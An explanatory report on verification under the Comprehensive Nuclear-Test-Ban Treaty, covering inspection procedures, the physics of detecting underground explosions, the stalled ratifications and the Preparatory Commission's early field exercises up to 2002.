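# Simulated On-Site Inspections Under the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty: Kazakhstan 2008, Jordan 2014, Namibia 2026

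## On-site inspections under the test ban and why none can yet be requested

An on-site inspection is a search on the ground, across up to 1,000 square kilometres, for evidence that a state has secretly set off a nuclear explosion. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996, provides for such inspections as the final step in its verification system. None has ever taken place, and none can be requested until the treaty enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, nine of which have not ratified. Until then, a Preparatory Commission of signatory states in Vienna is building the verification system. It has rehearsed inspections in full-scale simulations in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in October and November 2026. The commission is commonly called the CTBTO, although the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization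 itself will be established only when the treaty enters into force.

### What the treaty bans

Article I of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) forbids every member state to set off a "nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and requires it to prevent others from doing so in places under its control. "Any other nuclear explosion" includes explosions for civilian purposes such as large-scale excavation. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), China insisted on an exemption for these until the last stage of the negotiations. It obtained a clause that allows a review conference to consider the question ten years after entry into force. Permitting even one such explosion would require consensus at that conference and an amendment that no state votes against.

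The treaty does not define an explosion or set a minimum size. Chalmers and Wingo report in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2024) that the nuclear-armed signatories seem to have settled on a "zero yield" reading. The American version prohibits tests that create a self-sustaining supercritical chain reaction, the runaway fission that powers a bomb, but allows experiments that stop short of that point. Even a tiny explosion therefore breaks the treaty, and it is far harder to detect than a large one.

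### How states would notice a test

The International Monitoring System is the largest of the verification system's four parts. The treaty's Protocol, included in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, prescribes 170 seismic stations to record ground tremors, 80 stations to sample the air for radioactive material, 60 infrasound stations to detect low-frequency pressure waves in the atmosphere, and 11 hydroacoustic stations to detect sound in the oceans. With its laboratories, the finished network will have 337 facilities. The stations already in place are collecting data although the treaty is not yet in force, as the commission's head, Robert Floyd, pointed out in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

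The recordings go to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Its analysts screen out events that look natural or non-nuclear and send the states the raw data and the Centre's bulletins. The Protocol leaves the final judgement on any event to the states.

Chalmers and Wingo cite a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that a state wanting 90 per cent confidence of escaping detection by the seismic network would have to keep an underground test below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive. The Hiroshima bomb released the equivalent of about 15,000 tons. But even a strong seismic signal can leave room for argument. The British government has maintained that no remote method can establish beyond doubt that an underground event was man-made and nuclear, so settling the question requires an on-site inspection.

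Before requesting an inspection, a state can use the second part of the system, consultation and clarification. It may put its question directly to the state it suspects, which must reply within 48 hours. It may also go through the organisation's staff or the Executive Council, the body of 51 states that will take most decisions on compliance. The Council route takes at most 96 hours. Seeking clarification first is not compulsory, but states "should, whenever possible" do so, and a request for an inspection must either give the results or explain why the state did not try.

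That soft wording hides a disagreement. According to Chalmers and Wingo, Israel, India and Pakistan wanted consultation to be mandatory before any decision on an inspection, while other delegations feared that a state under suspicion could use it to stall. Member states of the commission began drafting guidelines for consultation in 2002, shelved them a year later and have not resumed work on them.

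Another part is a voluntary scheme in which states give notice of chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more, such as large mining blasts, so that nobody mistakes them for nuclear tests. The last part is on-site inspection. The treaty has no routine inspections, and states make no declarations for inspectors to check. Every inspection would therefore begin with a government suspecting a nuclear test, either by another state or in a place outside any state's territory.

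### From request to report

Once the treaty is in force, any state that has ratified it may request an inspection on the territory of any other, or in an area outside every state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas. The request must be based on data from the monitoring network, from the requesting state's own technical means, such as satellites or seismometers, or from both. It must give the event's estimated location, depth and time, with margins of error, and include a map of the area to be searched.

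After receiving a request for an inspection, the Director-General, who will lead the organisation's staff, has two hours to acknowledge it, six to pass it to the suspected state and 24 to send it to all the others. The suspected state has 72 hours to explain itself once the Director-General asks. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of the inspection request's arrival. Approval requires votes in favour from 30 of the council's 51 members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and 22 members can prevent an inspection by withholding their support. The requesting state and the suspected state may join the debate but not vote.

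The inspection team must reach the country's border within six days of the request. If the Council uses its full 96 hours, the team has two days left, which is feasible only because staff start preparing as soon as a valid request comes in. The inspected state gets at least 24 hours' notice. It must bring the team to the inspection area within 36 hours of arrival, and the inspectors must begin work within 72 hours of arrival, so the inspection starts at most nine days after the request. The deadlines are short because aftershocks die away by the day and some of the most telling radioactive traces decay quickly, according to CTBTO's *On-site inspection*.

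Except during drilling, the inspection team may have at most 40 members at any one time, including support staff such as interpreters. No citizen of the requesting or the inspected state may belong to it. The requesting state may send an observer, whom the inspected state can refuse, but the refusal is recorded in the inspection report. The inspection area must be continuous, no larger than 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. The CTBTO's 2009 brochure *On-site inspections* compares the maximum area to the size of Berlin.

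An inspection has an initial period and a continuation period. The initial period runs to the 25th day after the Council's approval, by which time inspectors must send the Council a progress report. During it, they may use only the less intrusive techniques, such as visual observation, radiation measurements, sampling and recording aftershocks. The continuation period then runs to day 60 and allows geophysical surveys of what lies underground. The team can ask for up to 70 more days if it considers them essential, for a maximum of 130 in total. The treaty does not make this maximum conditional on drilling, although the 2009 brochure does.

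The Council votes at several points along the way, and the threshold varies.

| Council decision | Votes needed, out of 51 | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the inspection | 30 in favour | 96 hours from the request |
| Stop it after the progress report | 26 for stopping | 72 hours from the report |
| Allow drilling | 26 in favour | 72 hours from the proposal |
| Extend it beyond day 60 | 26 in favour | 72 hours from the team's request |
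| Reject the team's advice to finish early | 34 for rejecting | 72 hours from the recommendation |

At least 30 governments must vote to launch an inspection. Once the team is in the field, the inspection continues unless a majority votes to end it within three days of the progress report.

The team's final report is a factual account of what the inspectors did and found, how far the inspected state cooperated, and how much access it gave. Inspectors who disagree may attach their own observations. The inspected state sees a draft and has 48 hours to comment. The report then goes to every state party, and the Council considers whether anyone has broken the treaty and whether the request was an abuse. If it finds a violation, the full conference of member states can suspend the violator's rights or recommend collective measures, and either body can take the case to the United Nations. A state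 that made a frivolous request may have to pay for the preparations, and may temporarily lose its right to request inspections or to sit on the Council.

Under the CTBT, governments rather than inspectors must decide whether a breach has occurred. Chalmers and Wingo contrast this with the regimes for nuclear safeguards and chemical weapons, in which governments can turn to a professional secretariat for help with that decision.

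The Council's first vote is probably the weak point. The National Academy of Sciences, whose study Chalmers and Wingo also quote on this point, conceded that the Council might demand so much evidence that it never calls an inspection. This worry is reasonable because inspections are most useful when the remote data are ambiguous, which is also when it will be hardest to persuade 30 governments in four days. Some of the evidence may also come from one country's satellites or intelligence services. That country may not want to share it, and other governments may not trust it.

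### Managed access

A state that admits 40 foreign inspectors with instruments also has secrets unrelated to nuclear testing, and the inspection area may well include military sites. Managed access is the set of rules for negotiating how close inspectors may come to places the state wants to protect. The state may cover sensitive equipment, keep photographs of sensitive sites that have no bearing on the inspection, and limit radiation measurements to showing whether the relevant types and energies are present. Inspectors may not enter buildings during the initial period, except to walk through one to reach a mine or cavern.

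The state's strongest tool is the restricted-access site, an area it closes to inspectors. The Protocol limits each site to four square kilometres and their total area to 50. Sites must be at least 20 metres apart, presumably to leave inspectors a way through. The total limit is a twentieth of the largest possible inspection area, but it does not shrink with the area, so a much larger share of a smaller one could be closed.

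Inspectors may set up equipment at the boundary of a restricted site and see everything in the open inside it. To enter, they must first do what they can from outside, and then make a credible case to the inspected state that they cannot fulfil their mandate without going in. Some of them may then enter for specific tasks, on terms the two sides negotiate.

The Protocol gives the inspected state the final decision on any access, although the CTBTO tells the public that the state must provide full access to the area. A state that refuses access must offer another way of answering the inspectors' questions, and it may not use this right to hide a violation. Nobody on site can enforce either duty. The sanction is the inspection report, which would put the refusal before the Executive Council. Much of an inspection would therefore consist of argument between the team leader and the inspected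 state's representatives. The exercises rehearse this, with a team of experts playing the inspected state.

### The 44 ratifications

No on-site inspection can be requested until the treaty enters into force. Under Article XIV, that happens 180 days after all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have deposited their ratifications. The list consists of states that formally took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, and also appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with power or research reactors. Any one of the 44 can block entry into force by not ratifying.

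Nine are missing. Lederer, in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at* (2026), lists them for the Associated Press:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the treaty but never ratified it.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia signed and ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023.

The United States has not ratified the treaty. The Senate refused its consent in October 1999, and President Obama announced in 2009 that he would seek it again but never did. Russia ratified in 2000 but later withdrew its ratification, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, to "mirror" the American position. The withdrawal raised the number of states that must still ratify before the treaty can take effect from eight to nine. Russia remains a signatory, with a duty not to act against the treaty's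 object and purpose, and Floyd told Kommersant that Russian experts were taking part in the Namibia exercise.

Only ratifications by the 44 states listed in the treaty's Annex 2 count toward its entry into force. Tonga, which is not one of them, became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026 (CTBTO, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026), so the count stayed at 35 of 44. In September, Russia's foreign ministry called the prospects of entry into force hazy and attributed this to the position of several countries, including the United States (RIA Novosti, *МИД оценил перспективы вступления в силу запрета на ядерные испытания*, 2026). Daryl Kimball, director of the US-based Arms Control Association, was similarly pessimistic, saying that progress with the nine remaining states had ground to a halt (*The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

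### What is absent today

Only states parties can request an inspection, and there are none yet. The 179 governments that have ratified the treaty will become states parties when it takes effect. The Executive Council, which would receive requests and vote on them, does not exist yet either. Member states will elect it at a conference that must open within 30 days of entry into force. No state is yet obliged to let inspectors in.

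There are also no inspectors yet, so the experts who play them in the commission's exercises are called surrogate inspectors. Under the Protocol, states must propose candidates within 30 days of entry into force, and the staff must circulate the list within 60 days of entry into force. Each government then has 30 days to object to names on it. The treaty enters into force 180 days after the last required ratification, so if everyone uses the time allowed, settling the list will take about nine months from that ratification. The commission prepares in advance because the treaty requires the whole system to be ready at entry into force.

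The United States has accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, and both deny it. If the treaty were in force and the United States were a party to it, Washington could present its evidence to the Council and learn within four days whether an inspection team would be sent. For now, it can only repeat the accusation. Kimball argues that without inspections, very small explosions at the old test sites might go undetected and false accusations are harder to dispel. Inspections may be less useful for detecting such small explosions than he suggests. Chalmers and Wingo cite a finding that an inspection would very probably turn up evidence of an explosion above about 100 tons, but the American accusations concern very low yields.

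Governments can still open their sites by agreement. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments, which stay below the treaty's threshold. Such visits would require an invitation but no treaty. Surrogate inspectors likewise worked in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia because those governments agreed to host them.

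## How inspectors would search for an underground nuclear explosion

A state that wanted to test in secret would probably do so underground, because burial hides the details of the test and traps most of the radioactive debris. Every known nuclear explosion since 1980 has been underground. Inspectors would arrive with a location estimated mainly from seismic recordings, and would have to search from the surface for what remains of a cavity a few tens of metres wide.

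### What an explosion leaves in the ground

*Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a 1989 Office of Technology Assessment report to the US Congress, describes how an underground explosion forms a cavity. Within tens of milliseconds, the bomb vaporises its canister and the surrounding rock into a bubble of high-pressure steam and gas, which pushes the rock outwards. The cavity stops growing a few tenths of a second later, when the pressure has dropped to roughly that exerted by the weight of the rock above. Molten rock then collects at the bottom and solidifies with most of the radioactive products inside it.

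The cavity's radius in feet is about 55 times the cube root of the explosion's yield in kilotons. One kiloton, the equivalent of 1,000 tons of conventional explosive, makes a cavity with a radius of about 17 metres, and 100 tons makes one of about 8 metres. CTBTO's *On-site inspection techniques* gives 17 metres as the diameter for one kiloton. This may be a mistake for the radius, but the size also depends on the rock and the depth. American testers buried even their smallest devices at least 600 feet (about 180 metres) down.

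As the gas cools, it can no longer hold up the roof of the cavity. Rock falls in, the empty space moves upwards, and a column of rubble called a chimney forms above the cavity. This usually happens within hours but can take days or months. If the chimney reaches the surface, the ground sinks into a saucer-shaped crater. *Delayed signatures of underground nuclear explosions* (Carrigan, Sun and colleagues, 2016) describes a 1989 Nevada test whose chimney stopped 200 metres below the surface, so level ground is only weak evidence that no explosion took place.

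Settling rock also causes small aftershocks, and the testers themselves leave a shaft or a borehole, along with steel casing, pipes and cables.

Most of the radioactive material stays underground. Noble gases are the most likely to escape, because they hardly react with anything on their way up. Inspectors look mainly for xenon-133, a product of nuclear fission, and argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the surrounding rock and soil.

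### From 1,000 square kilometres to a few sites

The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the National Academy of Sciences study mentioned earlier, describes an inspection as a gradual narrowing of the search. Inspectors reduce the area to a few promising zones, choose specific sites within them, and look there for direct proof of a nuclear explosion. They may need to know the explosion's location to within a few kilometres to find gas, and to within about 100 metres to drill into the cavity. A circle with a radius of 100 metres covers about one thirty-thousandth of the largest inspection area.

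The treaty allows the less intrusive techniques first. These are mostly the ones that cover ground fastest, so this order largely suits the search.

Inspectors begin with a flight over the area. The treaty's Protocol, as published by the U.S. Department of State, allows this flight to last up to 12 hours in total, no higher than 1,500 metres, with at most four inspectors on board. They may bring binoculars, cameras and passive location-finding equipment. From the air and later on foot, they look for craters, cracks, disturbed vegetation and signs of recent digging or drilling. Mines, quarries, oil wells and natural sinkholes can all look suspicious. Further flights may carry infrared cameras and gamma-ray detectors only if the inspected state agrees, so a state can deny inspectors their quickest way of measuring radiation over a large area.

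Aftershocks can point to a cavity that has left no mark on the surface. Inspectors would set out about 40 small groups of seismometers, roughly one for every 25 square kilometres. According to *Seismic aftershock monitoring for on-site inspection purposes* (Labak, Arndt and Villagran, 2009), the system must detect tremors as weak as magnitude −2. Such a tremor moves the ground about ten thousand times less than a magnitude 2 earthquake. The team would next search around any tight cluster of tremors. Natural earthquakes and collapsing mine workings also produce clusters, although explosions generally set off fewer and weaker aftershocks than earthquakes of similar size.

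An absence of aftershocks is harder to interpret. In Nevada in 2018 and 2019, American researchers set off four chemical explosions in a deep borehole through loose sediment. The 50-ton blast triggered thousands of tiny aftershocks and the 10-ton blast hundreds, but the two 1-ton blasts triggered none that the instruments could detect, according to *Analysis of Source Physics Experiment Explosion Triggered Aftershocks* (2020). The type of rock matters too. Earlier blasts in granite did not produce as many aftershocks as the largest blast in sediment, according to *Variations in Aftershock Behavior Following a Large Underground Chemical Explosion in Alluvium* (2019).

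Gamma surveys look for radiation above the natural level, mostly from vehicles but also with hand-held instruments. The energy of the gamma rays shows which radioactive substance emits them. Uranium-bearing rock and fallout or debris from tests before the ban can also raise the readings. This is a particular problem at old test sites, where a new explosion might be easiest to hide. A well-contained explosion may leave nothing on the surface for a gamma detector to find.

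The team also samples soil, water, plants, air and the gas trapped in shallow ground. It should analyse samples on site whenever possible. It may send a sample away only if it shows that it cannot do the analysis on site, and at least two approved laboratories must then examine the sample. The inspected state may keep a portion of every sample and may limit the analysis to checking whether relevant substances are present.

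Measuring radioactive xenon in soil may require 2,000 litres of gas, which the team would have to draw from about 20 cubic metres of ground if pores made up a tenth of the volume. Pumping out that much can pull in air from the surface, which dilutes the sample and may contain radioactive xenon from a distant reactor. Inspectors can check for this by measuring radon, a natural radioactive gas that is much more abundant in soil than in the open air. A sudden fall in radon suggests that surface air has got in.

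The geophysical surveys of the continuation period usually follow up places that earlier results have marked out.

| Survey | What it can reveal | What can look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mapping | Iron in pipes, cables and shafts | Scrap metal, pipelines, iron-rich rock |
| Gravity mapping | The missing mass of a cavity | Natural caves, old mines |
| Ground-penetrating radar | Shallow buried objects | Ordinary pipes, boulders |
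| Electrical conductivity | Shallow metal, deeper cavities, changes in the water table | Buried wiring, natural variations in groundwater |
| Active seismic surveys and resonance seismometry | Cavities, rubble and fractured rock | Caves, mines, natural fractures |

The equipment around a cavity may be easier to find than the cavity. By a rough calculation, if a one-kiloton explosion 180 metres down left an empty cavity with a radius of 17 metres, the missing rock would weaken gravity at the surface by at most about one part in 100 million. That is close to the limit of portable instruments, and the signal from a 100-ton explosion at the same depth would be a tenth as strong. A steel borehole casing that comes near the surface is much easier to detect with a magnetometer.

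The inspected state may have closed the place that interests the team. The National Research Council argues that this could help the inspectors, because the closed sites might show them where to sample. It adds that each site can cover only four square kilometres, so inspectors could still work about 1,000 metres from the point above the explosion, near enough for gas sampling, geophysical surveys and a slanted borehole. The argument about distance is stronger, because an innocent state would close its military sites too, and a closed site is therefore little evidence of guilt.

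Inspectors drill last, after using other techniques to locate the cavity, because a borehole that misses it would be inconclusive. Drilling can recover solidified rock from the cavity floor. This rock should be highly radioactive, so it requires strict safety precautions. Fresh fission products in once-molten rock hundreds of metres down would have almost no innocent explanation.

### Why the first weeks matter

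A radioactive gas loses half its remaining atoms in each half-life, so the fraction left after *t* days is (1/2)^(t/T), where *T* is the half-life. *Evaluation of subsurface transport processes of delayed gas signatures* (Carrigan, Sun and Antoun, 2022) gives half-lives of 5.24 days for xenon-133 and 34.95 days for argon-37. Twenty-five days is 4.8 half-lives of xenon-133 but 0.7 of argon-37.

| Days since the explosion | Xenon-133 left | Argon-37 left |
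|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30% | 84% |
| 25 | 4% | 61% |
| 60 | 0.04% | 30% |
| 130 | 0.000003% | 8% |

These percentages are based on the time since the explosion, but the treaty's inspection periods start when the Council approves the inspection, so the real figures on any given day of an inspection would be lower. If a government spent two weeks gathering evidence before requesting an inspection, the inspectors would have about a sixth of the xenon and three-quarters of the argon they could otherwise have found.

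Argon-37 suits an inspection because its half-life is short enough for a small quantity to give a strong signal and long enough for a team to finish its work, as Aalseth, Day and colleagues (2010) point out in *Measurement of 37Ar to support technology for On-site Inspection*. The National Research Council expected that inspectors could probably detect noble gases within 150 days of a one-kiloton explosion. After 150 days, only about 5 per cent of the argon-37 would remain, and practically none of the xenon-133.

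Gas also takes time to reach the surface. In the first weeks, heat and pressure from the explosion push it up through cracks. After that, it rises mainly through barometric pumping, which is driven by weather-related changes in atmospheric pressure. Falling pressure draws gas up through the cracks, and rising pressure forces some of it back down. Between swings, some of the gas seeps into the surrounding rock and stays there, so the next fall in pressure lifts it from a higher point.

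To see how fast the early stage can be, the 2016 team injected a tracer gas into the chimney of the 1989 Nevada test for ten days, at a pressure far below what the heat of a real explosion would generate. The tracer reached the surface in less than two days. Their model suggested that barometric pumping alone would have taken months. Carrigan and colleagues conclude that an inspection should start as soon as possible, to catch the strongest signals. But they tested only one site, which had deep vertical cracks, and gas can rise much more slowly elsewhere. After a one-kiloton chemical explosion in Nevada in 1993, one tracer took months longer than another to cross 400 metres of rock.

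Weather also affects daily work. In the 2012 injection experiment, shifts in atmospheric pressure changed the tracer's concentration almost a hundredfold. At one station the tracer disappeared when the pressure rose and returned when the pressure fell. A team should therefore sample when atmospheric pressure is falling. Radon levels at the site also rose to 10 to 15 times their later values while the chimney was under pressure. Radon is quick to measure, so inspectors might use a radon survey to find where gas is rising before they spend time on large xenon samples.

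### Innocent sources of xenon and argon

Both gases also come from sources other than nuclear explosions. Factories that make radioactive isotopes for medicine are the main source of radioactive xenon in the world's air, according to *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution* (Hoffman and Berg, 2018). Nuclear power stations, research reactors and hospitals that give patients xenon-133 also release it. *A Method for Identification and Assessment of Radioxenon Plumes by Absorption* cites estimates of up to 10^11 becquerels a day from one power reactor (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). A medical isotope factory has sometimes released 10^15 becquerels within hours, as much as that reactor would emit in 27 years at that rate.

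Analysts try to distinguish an explosion from other sources of xenon by comparing xenon isotopes. The ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 may be ten thousand times higher after an underground explosion than in a release from a reactor. But xenon-135 has a half-life of only about nine hours, so hardly any would be left when inspectors arrived. Isotope factories, which process freshly irradiated uranium, can also produce ratios that analysts cannot distinguish from those of an explosion, according to *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* (2020). Unlike a remote monitoring station, inspectors can compare gas from the soil with the air above it. Xenon that is much more concentrated in the soil than in the air is unlikely to have drifted in from a factory.

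Argon-37 also forms naturally in soil, when neutrons from cosmic rays strike calcium. Riedmann and Purtschert (2011) reported the first measurements of this background in *Natural 37Ar Concentrations in Soil Air*. They found up to about 100 millibecquerels per cubic metre of soil air at depths of 1.5 to 2.5 metres, a hundred times the level in the atmosphere. They estimated that levels could reach 1,000 millibecquerels in high-altitude soils that are rich in calcium, such as those on limestone, and let little gas through.

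The detector that Aalseth and colleagues built can measure about 45 millibecquerels of argon-37 per cubic metre, so it would register the natural background in many places. A positive reading therefore means little until inspectors know the normal level at that spot. *The variability of Ar-37 concentrations in soil air* (2015) reports that the concentration at a single location varies over time by around 50 per cent either side of its average, which makes the normal level hard to establish. Sampling deeper should help, because few of the cosmic-ray neutrons that produce natural argon-37 get that far, while gas from an explosion comes from below. Riedmann and Purtschert found less than 20 millibecquerels per cubic metre below eight metres.

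An explosion in limestone also produces more argon-37, because the rock is rich in calcium. Limestone can therefore increase both the signal and the background that hides it.

### When inspectors find no gas

Inspectors can do everything right and still detect no gas at the surface after an explosion. After the blast, the surrounding rock springs back and forms a compressed ring around the cavity, which closes cracks. When the cavity's roof collapses, cold rubble condenses the steam that would otherwise drive gas upwards, and porous rock soaks up much of what remains. American testers learned to rely on these effects, and a state hiding a test could do the same.

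The team may also sample the wrong place or arrive too late. Jordan, Stauffer and colleagues (2015), in *Radionuclide Gas Transport through Nuclear Explosion-Generated Fracture Networks*, simulated explosions in granite and volcanic tuff. Rock porosity and crack width most affected when gas reached the surface and how long it stayed detectable, and wider cracks had opposite effects in the two rocks. Nobody can yet reliably predict this timing for a particular site. Ortiz, Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting multiphase flow and tracer transport for an underground chemical explosive test*, forecast how gas would spread underground from a chemical explosion in Nevada in October 2023. They had tested the rock beforehand, but their forecasts matched the measurements only to within a factor of about ten at several nearby boreholes and were far too low at two others. Inspectors in an unfamiliar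 country would know much less about the ground.

North Korea's tests show that radioactive gas from an underground explosion may be detected weeks later or not at all. Stations in Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon in April 2013, almost two months after that year's test, when less than 0.1 per cent of the original xenon-133 would have remained. The gas was probably released suddenly when North Korea opened a tunnel or drilled into the cavity. The seismic signals from the 2009 test looked like an explosion, but no monitoring station reported radioactive material from it.

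The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* suggested that, in such a case, supporters of the treaty might say an on-site inspection is needed, while opponents might say that only radioactive material proves a nuclear explosion. An inspection might not settle that argument. The National Research Council thinks a borehole casing, signs of containment work or a rubble zone may be sufficient evidence even without radioactive material. Governments on the Executive Council could reasonably disagree, since a large chemical explosion can also leave a cavity, aftershocks and buried cables.

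The National Research Council is confident that an inspection would find evidence of an explosion with a yield above about 100 tons, provided that the location is known precisely enough in advance and nobody hinders the inspectors. It expects inspections to be largely ineffective for explosions well below that yield unless inspectors have other help, such as intelligence from human sources.

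## How the commission came to hold exercises, 1996 to 2007

The treaty lists the techniques that inspectors may use but leaves most of the detail to an operational manual. In 1996 that manual did not exist, and nobody had chosen the instruments or trained an inspector. The signatory states gave this work to the Preparatory Commission, which they created in New York on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature.

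### Authority to prepare

The founding text, the *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), requires the commission to make "all necessary preparations to ensure the operationalization" of the verification system at entry into force. For on-site inspections, the resolution names four tasks:

- write an operational manual with "all appropriate legal, technical and administrative procedures"
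- draw up a list of inspection equipment
- develop a training programme for inspectors
- obtain equipment, or make sure that it will be available, and run technical tests on it

The first conference of member states must approve the manual and the equipment list.

The resolution does not mention exercises. The commission's authority to hold them comes from its general duty to prepare, and the four tasks are only examples of that duty. This is a natural reading, since the only way to know whether a manual works is to try it. Experts from the signatory states took the same view from the start. Working Group B, the commission's committee on verification, set seven milestones for inspections in its *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997). The fifth was a "Full Scale Test", and the sixth was the completed manual. The group also wanted the commission's staff, the Provisional Technical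 Secretariat, to be able to run "mock inspections".

The resolution allows the commission to operate the monitoring stations provisionally before the treaty takes effect, but it may only prepare to support inspections "from the entry into force of the Treaty". It therefore has no power to send a team to investigate a real tremor.

### What replaces the mandate to inspect

A real inspection would need approval by a vote of the Executive Council, and the inspected state would be obliged to let the team in. Neither applies to an exercise, so the commission has to find a substitute for each part of the mandate.

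| | Real inspection | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Executive Council | The signatory states, through the commission |
| Reason | A suspicious event | An invented event |
| Place | Wherever the evidence points | A country that agrees to be the host |
| Basis for access | The treaty | An arrangement with the host |
| Inspectors | People on a list that governments have had a chance to challenge | Experts from signatory states and commission staff |
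| Result | A report on which the Council can act | Lessons for the commission |

The commission is supposed to decide by consensus. If that fails, the chair must wait 24 hours and try again, after which a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting can decide a matter of substance. All signatories share the costs on a scale adapted from the United Nations' own, and they can contribute money or equipment voluntarily. A state that has not paid in full within a year of being billed loses its vote.

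The commission can make its own agreements with states, as CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* explains. It had long done this for the monitoring network, and by the end of 2005 it had legal arrangements for stations in 84 countries. An exercise needs broader permission than a station, because dozens of foreigners must bring specialised instruments across the border, fly over the country and take samples from the ground.

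The host's agreement matters partly because of legal protection. Once the treaty is in force, member states will have to grant inspectors privileges and immunities, which a CTBTO commentary on national legislation (2013) lists among their standing obligations. Surrogate inspectors cannot rely on that obligation. The 1996 resolution provides for privileges and immunities only in Austria, where the commission has its seat, and only for its staff and for delegates. The commission concluded an agreement with Austria in its first week. Neither the treaty nor the resolution would protect an expert on loan from a government and working in Kazakhstan. The commission therefore has to settle such matters with each host, presumably along with customs, flight permits, safety and any damage to the land.

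The rest of the mandate is fictional. According to the Acronym Institute, the scenario for the 2008 exercise assumed that the treaty had entered into force in "20XX" and that both the accuser and the accused were member states. The Council's approval also has to be invented.

### First plans and first trials

Inspections were a low priority in the commission's first programme of work. The *Report of the First Session of the Preparatory Commission* (1997) set five tasks for the monitoring stations, five for the International Data Centre and one for inspections, all for the commission's second meeting in May 1997. The inspection task was to make initial proposals for procedures and support. The 1997 budget included $8.21 million for the monitoring network and $4.35 million for the data centre. This order made sense because stations produce useful data as soon as they are running, while no inspection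 could take place until the treaty took effect.

Working Group B then divided the inspection procedures into 27 subjects and ranked them. It gave high priority to six, including overflights, sampling, the rights of the inspected state and confidentiality. It gave medium priority to training inspectors and low priority to the role of the requesting state's observer.

Some states held their own exercises without waiting for the commission. In October 1998, American and Russian experts met in Snezhinsk, a Russian nuclear weapons centre, for a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a scenario without going into the field. One of its aims, according to *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise*, was to examine how an inspection team would function in a given scenario.

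The commission's first field experiment followed in October 1999 at Semipalatinsk, the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. It made use of an explosion that others had set off in a tunnel there on 25 September, using 100 tons of chemical explosive. This was the second of three such blasts under a contract with the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. According to the National Nuclear Center of Kazakhstan's *Series of “Omega” Calibration Experiments of Nuclear Testing Monitoring System*, the blasts served mainly to calibrate seismic instruments, but the organisers also wanted to make inspection trials possible. The commission used the occasion to practise shipping equipment and deploying a team (Kassenova 2011, *Semipalatinsk*).

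### The American withdrawal

On 21 August 2001, two years after American money had paid for that explosion, the US representative told the other signatories in Vienna that the United States would keep paying for the monitoring network but would no longer fund or join activities related to on-site inspections.

The Bush administration opposed the treaty and did not intend to ask the Senate to reconsider its 1999 vote. Bleek's *White House to Partially Fund Test Ban Implementing Body* describes the new policy as an apparent compromise among officials. Some saw no obligation to finance an organisation whose treaty the United States would not ratify. Others argued that the country could benefit from both monitoring and inspections without ratifying. The policy kept support for monitoring, which was already useful because the United States received the network's data as a signatory. It could gain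 nothing from inspections unless the treaty entered into force.

The policy was hard to reconcile with the 1996 resolution, which requires all signatories to fund the commission and does not let them choose which activities to fund. Russia's foreign ministry said the policy was inconsistent with the obligations states had accepted by signing the treaty. Other governments asked the United States to reconsider.

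Bleek put the sum at stake at about $900,000 of the $20 million that the United States was due to pay for 2002. The loss of American specialists, who stayed away until 2009, probably mattered more. The United States had carried out more nuclear tests than any other country, and its experts knew a great deal about what an underground explosion leaves behind. It is difficult to establish how far this slowed the work. Other states' support was missing too, as no signatory offered the commission any specialised inspection equipment in 2002.

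The United States later also fell behind on its other payments. In May 2007 it lost its vote in the commission, with $38 million outstanding since 2002 (The Washington Times, 2007). At the 2002 rate, six years of withheld inspection money would come to a little over $5 million, so most of the debt must have had other causes.

### Kazakhstan in 2002 and 2005

The other signatories carried on. The commission held a field experiment in Slovakia in October 2001, then returned to Semipalatinsk in September 2002 for a much more ambitious one. More than 25 surrogate inspectors from 17 signatory states and the secretariat spent three weeks there.

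CTBTO's annual report for 2002 describes how the organisers simulated a secret nuclear test. They detonated 12.5 tonnes of chemical explosive about 200 metres down an unused borehole, then set off several charges of a few kilograms each to imitate aftershocks. They did not tell the inspectors what they had done. The team had to search 450 square kilometres with nearly a dozen portable seismometers, six hours of low helicopter flight, and samples of soil and air. They had about one seismometer for every 40 square kilometres, whereas a real inspection would use one for every 25.

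In this experiment, the commission tried these techniques together for the first time, to see whether the results of one would help with another. It also rehearsed the hurried start of an inspection. A small group planned the search from a temporary support centre in Vienna, where staff combined commercial satellite images with the few available maps of the region. More than two tonnes of equipment then went to Almaty, Kazakhstan's largest city. Because the team was working on a former test site, the commission drew up health and safety rules and measured each participant's exposure to radiation. Nobody received more than the average background level.

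Chemical explosives do not produce xenon-133 or argon-37, so the team could use soil and air samples to test the sampling procedures but not to find the borehole. Six evaluators followed the work and recorded several hundred lessons. In its chapter on inspections, the commission did not report whether the team found the explosion site.

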